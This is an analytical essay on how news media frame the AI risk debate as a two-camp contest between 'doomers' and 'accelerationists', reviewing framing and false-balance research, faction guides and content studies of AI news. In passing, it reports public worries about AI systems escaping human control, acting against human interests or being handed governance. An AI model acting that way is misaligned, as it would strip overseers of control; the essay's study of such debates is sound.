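# How News Coverage Turns Disagreements About AI Risk into a Two-Camp Story

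## The two-camp story and the questions it may leave out

News reports about artificial intelligence (AI) often present the dispute over its risks as a contest between people who want to build the technology faster and people who want to slow it down. A two-camp story is an account that sorts the parties into two opposed sides like these, usually speed against caution. Reporters call those who expect catastrophe "doomers" and those who want to build AI as fast as possible "accelerationists", and both words are often used in a hostile way. In January 2024 the British magazine Prospect used both words to explain a crisis at the AI company OpenAI, saying that doomers feared advanced AI might eliminate humanity and accelerationists hoped it would save lives. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, described "warring camps" with a cautious middle.

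Some journalists distrust the two-camp story. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, told the audience of the US broadcaster NPR that the dispute has many voices rather than two sides. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, criticized the labels. He argued that few people who raise safety concerns think humanity is doomed, and that nobody calls a supporter of electricity regulation an "electricity doomer". In his view, most of the supposed optimists doubt that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is coming, and they hold the same opinions about AI that they held about crypto or social media, some enthusiastic and some hostile.

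If Yglesias is right, the "speed" and "caution" sides disagree about pace because they disagree about what AI will become. A reader who hears only about pace would miss the underlying disagreement. But the two-camp story also has a fair defence, because when a legislature votes yes or no on a bill, there are two sides.

### Frames

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent to promote a particular view of an issue. That view can have four parts: what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame or praise, and what to do about it. His example was American news coverage of the Cold War, in which reporters treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheist aggressors and pointed to US support for the other side as the remedy.

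In the two-camp story, the problem is the pace of AI. The cause is either reckless companies or meddling regulators, depending on who is speaking, and the moral judgement depends on which one is blamed. The remedy is to speed up AI development or slow it down.

Entman thought omissions could matter as much as inclusions, and he illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. 72 percent chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same option as 400 certain deaths, 22 percent chose it.

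His political example is closer to the AI case. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American reporters presented two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions first with war likely later. They covered the dispute between the two thoroughly. They hardly mentioned negotiation because no prominent politician was arguing for it, and without coverage it gained few supporters. So coverage of a loud debate can be fair to both sides and still leave out other options.

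Entman also cited the sociologist William Gamson's point that once a term for an issue has caught on, a speaker who uses a different one risks losing credibility or confusing the audience. People trying to explain a worry about AI can face this difficulty when they are first asked whether they are "doomers". Entman cautioned, however, that finding a frame in a text does not show that readers absorbed it. Only experiments on readers can settle that.

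### Conflict and false balance

The two-camp story uses the conflict frame, which presents an issue mainly as a clash between people or groups. In *Framing European Politics*, Semetko and Valkenburg (2000) measured how common this frame is by content analysis, in which researchers code and count features of texts by fixed rules. Their coders answered twenty yes-or-no questions about each of some 2,600 stories in the Dutch press and on Dutch television in 1997. Three of the questions formed the conflict scale: whether the story reflected disagreement, whether one party reproached another, and whether it referred to "two sides or to more than two sides" of the issue.

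On a scale from 0 to 1, the conflict frame averaged 0.39, second only to the frame that assigns responsibility for a problem, at 0.50. The most serious newspaper, NRC Handelsblad, scored 0.49 on the conflict frame, compared with 0.32 for the more sensational Telegraaf and 0.17 for a light television programme. At least in the Netherlands, conflict framing is, surprisingly, more common in the serious press, and it goes along with covering politics.

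Their third question limits what this scale can show about AI news, because a coder would answer yes whether a story had two sides or five. A high conflict score therefore shows that journalists report AI as a quarrel, but not whether they present it as one between two camps.

False balance is a different fault, in which a reporter gives two positions equal weight when the evidence behind them is unequal. The classic study, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), examined a random sample of 636 articles on global warming from four leading US newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with whether human activity contributes to warming, 52.65 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that it does and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain the warming. Another 35.29 percent reported both views but stressed the human contribution, which best matched the state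 of the science.

The two researchers then applied the same test to coverage of what governments should do, and counted 78.20 percent of the relevant articles as "balanced" between cautious, voluntary steps and urgent, mandatory ones. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepted that coverage of the science had been poor but objected, correctly, that the study mixed up scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. Climate scientists can establish that people are warming the planet, but whether a carbon rule should be mandatory also depends on costs and values, so newspapers should report both sides of that question.

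The habit is not permanent, either. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* extended the work to 4,856 articles from 17 newspapers in five countries between 2005 and 2019. Lucy McAllister, its lead author, told Cosmos that nine in ten articles reported the human contribution to climate change accurately, although historically conservative newspapers were less accurate.

The climate comparison only partly applies to AI. The Boykoffs judged newspapers on one factual question where experts largely agreed, and the reporters' mistake was to give a fringe view half the space. A dispute about AI usually contains several questions, and where experts are split on one of them, equal space is not false balance. The mistake in AI coverage may be to give all the space to two views and leave out others.

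### Why newsrooms like two sides

Two-sided conflict is the easiest kind to write about. *Who's Afraid of Conflict?*, a study of election news, notes that journalists look for stories in which they can pit two sides against each other, partly because such stories attract attention and partly because they meet the professional standard of balanced reporting.

Journalists' lack of time and expertise also encourages the two-camp story. Boykoff and Boykoff cite earlier research which found that journalists often balance opposing views instead of checking scientific claims, since the typical journalist has neither the time nor the training to check them. This is tempting with AI because a reporter can't find out before a deadline whether a future system will obey its makers, but can find one professor who says it will and another who says it won't.

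Limited space also pushes coverage towards two camps. The same authors point out that new and complicated ideas take longer to explain than familiar ones, so equal room favours whoever has the simpler case. A short article has room for two quotations. A third speaker, who agrees with the first about the danger and with the second about the remedy, needs a paragraph of explanation before the quotation makes sense, and editors cut that paragraph. Boykoff and Boykoff (2007), in *Climate change and journalistic norms*, add that reporters prefer personalities to institutions and crises to slow developments. In climate news, the result was stories that set two scientists against each other.

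Reporters also have unusual freedom to choose who represents each side in AI debates. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, observe that events drive these debates, rather than an election or parliamentary timetable, and that journalists have more say in such cases over who gets standing, meaning who appears in the news as a speaker and not only as a subject. Professional norms therefore don't explain everything about the coverage. Brüggemann and Engesser (2017), in *Beyond false balance*, traced climate reporters' treatment of contrarian voices to the reporters' own interpretations as well as to professional norms.

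Some sources also want an opponent. In a crude example from climate politics, industry groups drafted a plan, leaked to the press in 1998, to recruit sympathetic scientists, train them in public relations and judge success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. Sources can benefit from an opponent without such a plan. People who define themselves by their opponents will give reporters an opposing quotation without being asked. The Independent reported that for some followers of effective accelerationism, an online movement for faster technological progress, the whole point is to resist regulation and push back against doomers.

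### Four questions behind the quarrel

Much of the disagreement among experts comes down to four questions. Each can be a crux, meaning its answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute.

- **Timelines:** how soon will AI match or surpass people at most intellectual work? Someone who expects this in three years and someone who expects it in fifty will disagree about nearly every policy.
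- **Alignment difficulty:** how hard is it to make an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend? Some researchers expect ordinary engineering to be enough, and others expect it to fail in ways that nobody notices in time.
- **Misuse or misalignment:** misuse is harm by people who use AI for bad ends, such as a criminal who plans a cyberattack with it. Misalignment is harm that arises because the system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Locking the criminal out does nothing about the second problem.
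- **Slowing down:** would it help? A delay is useful only if people do something with the extra time, and only if rivals do not simply use it to catch up.

Suppose each of these questions had a yes-or-no answer: will AI of this kind arrive within ten years, is alignment hard, is misalignment a greater danger than misuse, and would slowing down help? There would be sixteen possible positions. The two-camp story usually presents two. The doomer answers yes to everything, and the accelerationist agrees that powerful AI is near but answers no to the rest. The story either leaves out the other fourteen or puts them in whichever camp shares their answer about slowing down, so each camp can include eight different sets of beliefs.

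Sixteen is the number of possible combinations of answers, and people may not be spread evenly across them. Somebody who thinks alignment is easy, for example, has little reason to fear misalignment most. Experts also answer in probabilities rather than choosing between two options. If the four answers always went together, readers could infer the other three from the answer on speed and would lose nothing by hearing only that one.

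People who agree that AI development should slow down may disagree about why. In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström separates people who think AI is dangerous because it is not intelligent enough from those who think it is dangerous because it is becoming too intelligent. Suppose one person from each group asks for a slowdown. The first has watched a bank's software turn down loans for bad reasons and wants companies to stop deploying systems that don't work. The second thinks the systems work alarmingly well and wants companies to stop training stronger ones. Better technology would ease the first person's worry but deepen the second's. A law on testing loan software would satisfy the first person, but the second would see it as a distraction. Häggström, who belongs to the second group, once hoped for a common front against the AI companies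 but has grown less confident that it is realistic.

People who agree about the danger can also disagree about speed. Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* describes one such split. Some people think superintelligence is inevitable, because of China or commercial competition, and that their own company or country had better build it first. Others think nobody should race towards it. Both groups may expect powerful AI soon and fear losing control of it, but they make different predictions about whether a rival would stop.

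In June 2026, some news coverage blurred the difference between wanting the option to pause AI development and calling for a pause. On June 4, the AI company Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors, and argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced systems. Fortune published *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) under a headline in which the company urged a global pause. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) made the same claim in its title, although the article included Anthropic's warning that if one company stopped, rivals would race ahead. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* came closer to Anthropic's position, reporting that companies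 should be *ready* to slow down.

Häggström, who wants development to stop as soon as possible, complained that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had asked for that. Anthropic planned to continue, arguing that a pause by one company would give the lead to competitors with weaker safety standards. Häggström wants governments and international agreements to remove that excuse. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), from a policy research group, instead disputes the premise that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Sorting these views into "for or against a pause" leaves out that Anthropic and Häggström disagree about what rivals can be made to do, and that the policy group disagrees with both about what the technology can become.

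A single actor can also belong to both camps. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes a June 2, 2026 executive order in which the Trump administration praised light regulation in one section and gave security officials new responsibilities in another. The group calls this incoherent. It might equally reflect a government that worries about misuse by hackers but not much about misalignment, which is a consistent position among the sixteen positions.

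### Three tests

Examples like these are easy to find, and a defender of the two-camp story could find others that support it. Whether the story misleads depends on three factual questions.

1. Does coverage take the two-camp form? Evidence that AI news contains conflict is not enough, for the reason the Dutch scale makes plain. Someone has to count the sides and check whether timelines, alignment difficulty and the kind of danger appear at all.
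2. Do experts' answers fail to line up on one axis? If nearly everyone who expects powerful AI soon also thinks alignment is hard, fears misalignment most and wants a slowdown, then speed against caution is a crude but honest summary.
3. Do readers lose something they need? Every news story leaves things out, and most omissions do no harm. The loss counts when it would change a judgement, as it might for a voter who supports a law against AI-assisted hacking in the belief that it also keeps AI systems under their makers' control.

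## How news guides sort the same people into camps

Since the spring of 2023, newsrooms have published short guides that name the factions in the AI dispute and list who belongs to each. The guides put Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who argues that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, in the same group each time, but they have put Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, in three different ones.

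### From killer robots to boosters

Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* came out on March 31, 2023, just after Elon Musk and others had signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. Despite the title, most of it is a list of worries, which are killer robots, job loss, bias, privacy and national security. Yudkowsky appears under killer robots. The list doesn't require anyone to belong to a camp, since one person can worry about both job loss and bias. In separate opinions, one of the two reporters wrote that preventing AI's development would in effect halt technological progress. The other complained that the most extreme warnings came from a rich subculture around effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and that harms already under way got little attention.

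ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (April 12, 2023) sorts people into four groups. "AI safety" people study how to make systems obey their makers. "AGI believers" are excited about building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as a person. "Doomers" have concluded that a powerful enough system will wipe out human life once someone turns it on. "Ethicists" have warned for years about biased and deceptive models, and many of them think that talk of the apocalypse exaggerates what AI can do and helps companies sell it. The safety people and the doomers use the same online forums and share some beliefs, but they disagree about how hard alignment is. At least one news guide therefore separated two groups by one of the four questions.

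In the June 2023 Fortune article *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*, Meyer (2023) wrote that the debate had "at least three extremes". One camp saw AI as a threat to civilization. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, represented another, which saw the AI boom as a continuation of Big Tech's exploitation of workers and users. The investor Marc Andreessen represented a third, and wanted everyone to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can". Both Whittaker and Andreessen dismissed the extinction warnings. Whittaker saw no evidence that AI was close to "malevolent superintelligence", and Andreessen thought the position was unscientific. If a reporter put all three camps on a line from speed to caution, Whittaker would end up beside the people whose main claim she rejects.

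*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a September 2023 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, divides people in the AI debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The doomsayers fear an AI that nobody can control. The reformers care about present harms, such as racist policing and contractors who do traumatic work for low pay. The warriors talk about China, terrorists and criminals. These groups nearly separate misalignment from misuse, with a third group for the harm AI does now. The essay is an opinion piece whose writers openly side with the reformers.

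Three years later, in September 2026, the AFP guide on eNCA had doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle. The table shows where four of these guides put seven well-known people. Besides Altman, Musk and Yudkowsky, they are:

- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
- Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google researcher
- Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton
- Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company dismissed her

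A dash means that the guide leaves the person out. Meyer named none of the seven.

| | Semafor, March 2023 | ITPro Today, April 2023 | *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions*, September 2023 | eNCA (AFP), September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | – | – | – | doomer |
| Altman | named, no group | AGI believer | warrior | cautious middle |
| Musk | named, no group | AGI believer | doomsayer | doomer |
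| Hinton | – | – | doomsayer | doomer |
| LeCun | – | – | – | accelerationist |
| Yudkowsky | killer robots | doomer | – | doomer |
| Gebru | – | ethicist | reformer | – |

Altman's labels differ because the guides judge him by different things. ITPro Today went by what he wants to build, the essay on Schneier's website by his public argument that regulation would protect people from criminals and terrorists, and AFP by how his company behaves politically. Each label has some truth in it, and Altman could have been called a doomsayer as well as a warrior on the evidence of a statement he endorsed earlier in 2023. Justen recalls in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a talk for new AI journalists, that the one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Amodei endorsed it as well.

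Musk is just as hard to classify. By April 2023 he had signed the letter asking for a pause and was reportedly about to start his own AI lab, so ITPro Today could have called him either a believer or a worrier.

Some of the gaps mean little, such as Hinton's absence from the two earliest guides, which appeared before he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Gebru's absence from AFP's list matters more, because all four guides from 2023 had a place for people who object to what AI is doing now, and AFP's has none.

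Yudkowsky is easy to place because he takes an extreme position on almost every question. He expects powerful AI soon, thinks it would kill everyone, and wants development stopped worldwide. This puts him at one extreme of the sixteen positions, whichever measure a guide uses. The guides disagree about people whose positions fall between the extremes.

### What AFP's camps combine

AFP chose Amodei as the best representative of the doomers inside the industry and listed Yudkowsky with him. Both men expect powerful AI soon and think it could be catastrophic. But Amodei's company, Anthropic, builds some of the world's most capable models, while Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should shut AI development down, with airstrikes on foreign data centers if necessary. They disagree about how hard alignment is and whether to slow down, two of the four questions.

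In a January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) told readers to "avoid doomerism". He called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" and said he believed deeply that humanity would prevail. Eight months later, AFP still classed him as a doomer. VandeHei (2026) explains his reasons for building AI more clearly in *How to think about the AI gods*, an Axios summary of a book by the journalist Kevin Roose. VandeHei called Amodei a "survivalist" and reported that he has likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard decided that once the blueprint for a bomb was known, America had to build it or lose to Nazi Germany. Someone who reasons this way can fear AI as much as Yudkowsky does and still decide to build it.

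People who worry about AI safety disagree about Anthropic. According to Justen, many in Yudkowsky's circle see it as one more company advancing a dangerous technology, and as hypocritical for talking about safety while it does so. Others, closer to the large funder Open Philanthropy, see a cautious company that can do safety research on the strongest models, press rivals to match its commitments and warn governments when something goes wrong. Justen discloses that his employer receives money from Open Philanthropy, but he gives both views. AFP mentioned that people call Amodei's stance hypocritical, but not that some of his harshest critics belong to the group in which it had just placed him.

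The accelerationist camp also groups people with different positions and interests. AFP's leading examples are Andreessen and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whose circle opposes regulation on principle. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, objects that small companies cannot absorb the costs of safety rules. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. AFP introduces LeCun, who has spent years calling warnings of existential danger overblown, with the words "also worth noting".

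LeCun's view is about how dangerous AI is, while the investors' view, as AFP describes it, is mostly about whether government should restrain it. A person could think extinction talk is overblown and still want tough rules for the companies, and Whittaker's view is close to that. AFP's grouping of LeCun with the investors makes sense only if doubting the danger is the same as opposing the rules.

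AFP's cautious middle has little to do with any of the four questions. AFP puts Google, Microsoft and Amazon there because they talk about safety while working to keep regulation to a minimum, and OpenAI because it speaks of AI's dangers "while still accelerating". Anthropic also warns about AI while building it, so by that standard Amodei should be in the middle with Altman. AFP separates the two by their past, noting that Amodei left OpenAI because he thought the company did not take the dangers seriously enough.

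The line AFP draws is real on regulation, where Andreessen's allies and Anthropic finance rival campaign efforts. But the guide misses a faction. Justen counts the populist wing of Donald Trump's movement, with Steve Bannon as its best-known voice, as a separate tribe that distrusts technology companies and worries about jobs, children and religious values. In July 2025 its members joined the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren in opposing a proposal to punish states that regulate AI, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Bannon wants restraint for reasons that have little to do with Yudkowsky's, and he doesn't belong with the cautious corporations either.

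### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Ten weeks after AFP's guide, Amodei was in the news as a man too willing to trust AI.

The argument had been building since October, when Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry. He said the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies because people think it is inevitable, and he urged his audience to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). On November 18, OpenAI posted a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

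On November 22 Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He was reacting to an Anthropic employee's announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, worked out with the company's model, Claude. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that in the same post Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter" than they are, and criticized colleagues who treat its arrival as inevitable. Altman had also said that month that people should have agency over the future, and neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

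In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) reported from unnamed sources that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Later in the article, she described this view as a consensus "among some employees". She relied on Amodei's public remarks for his own opinion. She also reported that he expects "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", and included Anthropic's reply that he has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

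Amodei replied on X the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, explained in Newsweek that he thought the reporting had blurred the question of whether AI should govern society with the question of whether an AI system should complete a particular task from beginning to end.

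Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He compared the case for it to the old argument for autocracy, and said that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

Anthropic's CEO thought that whether to let AI do something depends on the task. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published that afternoon, lists his examples as self-driving cars, the design of cancer drugs and programs that AI writes from start to finish. He thought letting AI do such things was "clearly desirable in many cases" and would save many lives. He also thought companies might have to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, and might need limits on AI that builds more powerful AI with too little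 supervision.

The distinction between AI doing a task and AI acting as a boss helps sort the evidence in Mills's first report. In February 2026 Amodei said that people would want to turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", which are tasks, like the self-driving car. The same month he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first, which is also a task. In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would run research projects and order people around, which would make the AI a boss, at least in a laboratory.

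Amodei's denial is hardest to reconcile with his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which imagines an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Although he offered this as one possible future and added that the AI's judgments could derive from human values, deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

AFP's story, which ran in The Straits Times as *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), set the denial beside the old quotations and noted that he had not addressed them. It left out the difference between governing and completing a task, so he appears to contradict himself. AFP also shortened his prediction about research. Mills had quoted him as saying that AI systems "will be the PIs", or principal investigators, the scientists who run a project. AFP began the quotation just after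 those words, at "will be the leaders", which makes a forecast about laboratories read as one about society.

Axios stood by its report. A spokesperson told Castro that it "speaks for itself" and that it had covered Anthropic's response at length. Axios and Amodei can both be right, because they were talking about different claims. The text of Mills's article was about "some decision-making power", and she attributed the worry about free will to critics, who saw a slippery slope. Amodei denied the headline, which contained the phrase "surrendering human free will". Something similar had happened in June, when headlines reported Anthropic's wish for the option to pause as a call for a pause.

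A serious objection to Amodei's distinction is that delegating enough tasks to AI may amount to letting it govern. If AI systems write the software, design the drugs, run the laboratories and advise the officials, people could lose control without voting to hand it over. Ball's silent consensus describes this kind of drift. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quoted, fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, although no machine has formally replaced anyone. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argued directly against Amodei that AI companies are racing to replace people with machines, that nobody voted for this, and that nobody would if given the chance.

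Amodei has conceded part of the objection, writing that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. The Straits Times pointed out that he did not say how much autonomy would be too much. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September.

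Amodei's rivals were closer to him than the word "clash" in the Axios headline implied. At a conference in November, Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei used. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while their products stayed the same, and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. All of these companies are automating more work, so they disagree about where to stop, and partly about who is sincere.

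Amodei's fears are about AI systems that nobody can yet trust, and his remarks about delegation are mostly about systems that have proved better than people. He could therefore be cast as a doomer in September and an advocate of machine rule in November without contradicting himself, though the two look like opposites on a line from speed to caution. Mills described the reasoning as conditional, saying that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control starts to look irrational. Someone can believe that alignment is very hard and also that, if it succeeds, a doctor should defer to the machine.

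Two people could agree on all four questions (timelines, alignment difficulty, the main danger and the value of a slowdown) and still disagree about whether to keep a person in charge when a reliable AI would save more lives.

### More than two factions

Coverage of AI does not always have two sides. Semafor listed five kinds of worry, ITPro Today four factions, Justen four tribes, Meyer at least three extremes, and the essay on Schneier's website three factions. McQue's guide for NPR, from the same month as AFP's, stressed how many voices there are, and even AFP found a third group.

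AFP's and Meyer's guides both have three groups, but Meyer's is better evidence against the two-camp story. AFP's three camps lie on a single line, with the middle defined by its distance from the ends, so a reader learns nothing more about timelines or alignment from the third camp. Meyer's three extremes cannot fit on one line.

Guides are also unusual articles, because a reporter who sets out to map factions will look for several. Mills's first report, a daily news story, presented the main contest as Anthropic against its rivals, although she noted lower down that executives outside Anthropic appeared divided among themselves. Far more people read stories like hers than read guides, and a handful of guides cannot show how often such stories describe two camps.

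## What studies of AI news coverage have counted

Researchers have analyzed large samples of AI news, some by hand and some with software. Their results show which dangers reporters write about and whom they quote, but give much less information about how often a story presents two camps. Two of the samples end before the disputes of 2023.

### Coverage before and after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, much AI news was about whether the products worked. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46 percent of the articles, and the reverse was true in 37 percent. The most common drawback was AI's technical shortcomings, which appeared in 53 percent. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few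 mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared.

Zai and colleagues' sample runs from November 14, 2020 to November 17, 2022, so it also ends just before ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched thirteen days later. Eleven coders analyzed 2,594 articles from eight newspapers in the US, the UK, Germany and Switzerland, and found some interpretation of AI in 1,588 of them. The most common frame, at 35.5 percent, was progress, which covers both AI's usefulness and concrete harms such as loss of privacy. Scientific uncertainty followed at 16 percent and economic consequences at 13.1 percent, and ethics came last.

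In the hand coding, most statements within the progress frame favoured AI. But when the researchers analysed the same articles with a topic model, a program that groups words that occur together, most statements in that frame came out as opposing it. They attributed this to the software handling context poorly, which is a reason to be careful with the larger automated counts that came later.

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's launch with coverage in the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, excluding those that require a subscription. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. A program labelled each of the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning with a speaker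 and a topic.

The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent between the two periods, and the label for warnings became three times as frequent. Two people read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other did so in 31 and 67.5 percent.

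Some of the new sentences were about particular harms, such as fraud. But the share describing a very broad or unspecified threat also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's. On its own, a phrase like "the dangers of AI" conveys little except alarm, because it could refer to scammers or to a system that nobody can control.

The sample ends on May 31, 2023, so it includes coverage of the March letter asking for a pause but almost no coverage of the one-sentence statement on extinction, which appeared on May 30. Some of the rise in warnings is presumably due to the letter, not ChatGPT. The researchers did not claim that ChatGPT caused the change.

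The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises the patterns of argument that João Magalhães and Rik Smit found in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. All three papers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, and compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. They described governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over that course, which is more than two parties and so counts against the two-camp story. However, treating AI as unavoidable partly prejudges whether slowing down would help. Magalhães thinks journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance.

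In *Framing Generative AI* (2026), Lee and Park analysed how The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal covered AI that produces text and images. The newspapers wrote most often about effects on society and the economy, and they attributed responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals.

### Which harms get into the news

The largest counts of harms come from one team, which has published two studies of articles from January 2022 to October 2024. Both used GDELT, a database that tracks online news worldwide, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick out the articles that reported harm and sort the harms into categories. The articles overlap, so agreement between the studies is weak confirmation.

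Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, covered 27 countries and found 16,312 articles that reported some harm. An article could count in several categories:

- societal risks, mainly economic damage and political deception: 50.6 percent
- legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy: 32.9 percent
- cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI: 14.2 percent
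- content safety, such as sexual images made without consent: 8.3 percent
- existential risks: 7.2 percent
- environmental risks: 1.9 percent

The existential category includes human extinction, loss of control and AI acting against human interests. These figures are approximate because the model's categories often differed from those the human coders chose. The researchers kept only the six categories in which the model caught at least 70 percent of the cases the coders had marked.

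The second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), narrowed the sample to 12,385 articles from six countries and took its categories from a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. This time the model matched the human coders well. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 36 percent of the articles, malicious use in 33 percent, and failures of AI systems in 19 percent. Malicious use was the most common category in the UK, at 38 percent, and socioeconomic harm was the most common in South Africa, at 45 percent, though the South African sample had only 206 articles. The smallest category, at 9 percent, includes the worry about delegating key decisions to AI, which Amodei and Axios argued about in November 2026.

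For the US, the researchers also compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets wrote about malicious use in 43.1 percent of their articles and left-leaning ones in 36.2 percent, but their concerns differed. The right-leaning articles included complaints that the government would use AI to suppress conservative opinion, while the left-leaning ones included worries that AI would spread far-right propaganda. Few articles mentioned terrorists asking a chatbot about biological weapons, which is closer to what most AI safety researchers mean by misuse.

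On system failures, left-leaning outlets tended to report that chatbots were unreliable and had weak guardrails, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about AI ending human life or taking control of civilization. Across the 27 countries, existential risk also appeared more often in right-leaning articles (9.1 percent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 percent). But outlets rated fully right-leaning supplied under 6 percent of the US articles, so a handful of websites could have produced the US pattern.

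### Whom reporters quote

Of the 208 AI articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded, 155 quoted someone from business and 134 quoted a researcher, programmer or other expert with no company tie. Only 35 quoted a politician or official, 32 a former company employee and eight an activist.

Benefits dominated in 71 percent of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product under discussion, compared with 12 percent of articles that quoted nobody with a stake. University researchers who were developing the product counted as having a stake.

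Zai and colleagues asked more narrowly who supplied each interpretation of AI. Journalists supplied 62.6 percent. Business people supplied about 36 percent of the rest, scientists 31 percent and politicians 9 percent. The automated count put politicians first because the software counted anyone who was the subject of a sentence. A minister who opened a laboratory would count, even if the article reported none of their opinions about AI.

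German coverage after ChatGPT's release was similar. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues collected 905 articles about text-generating AI, published in ten German newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. They found 1,247 quoted speakers, of whom 30.1 percent came from business, 29.8 percent from science and 12 percent from politics. Musk appeared 33 times and Altman 32, together only about 5 percent of the total.

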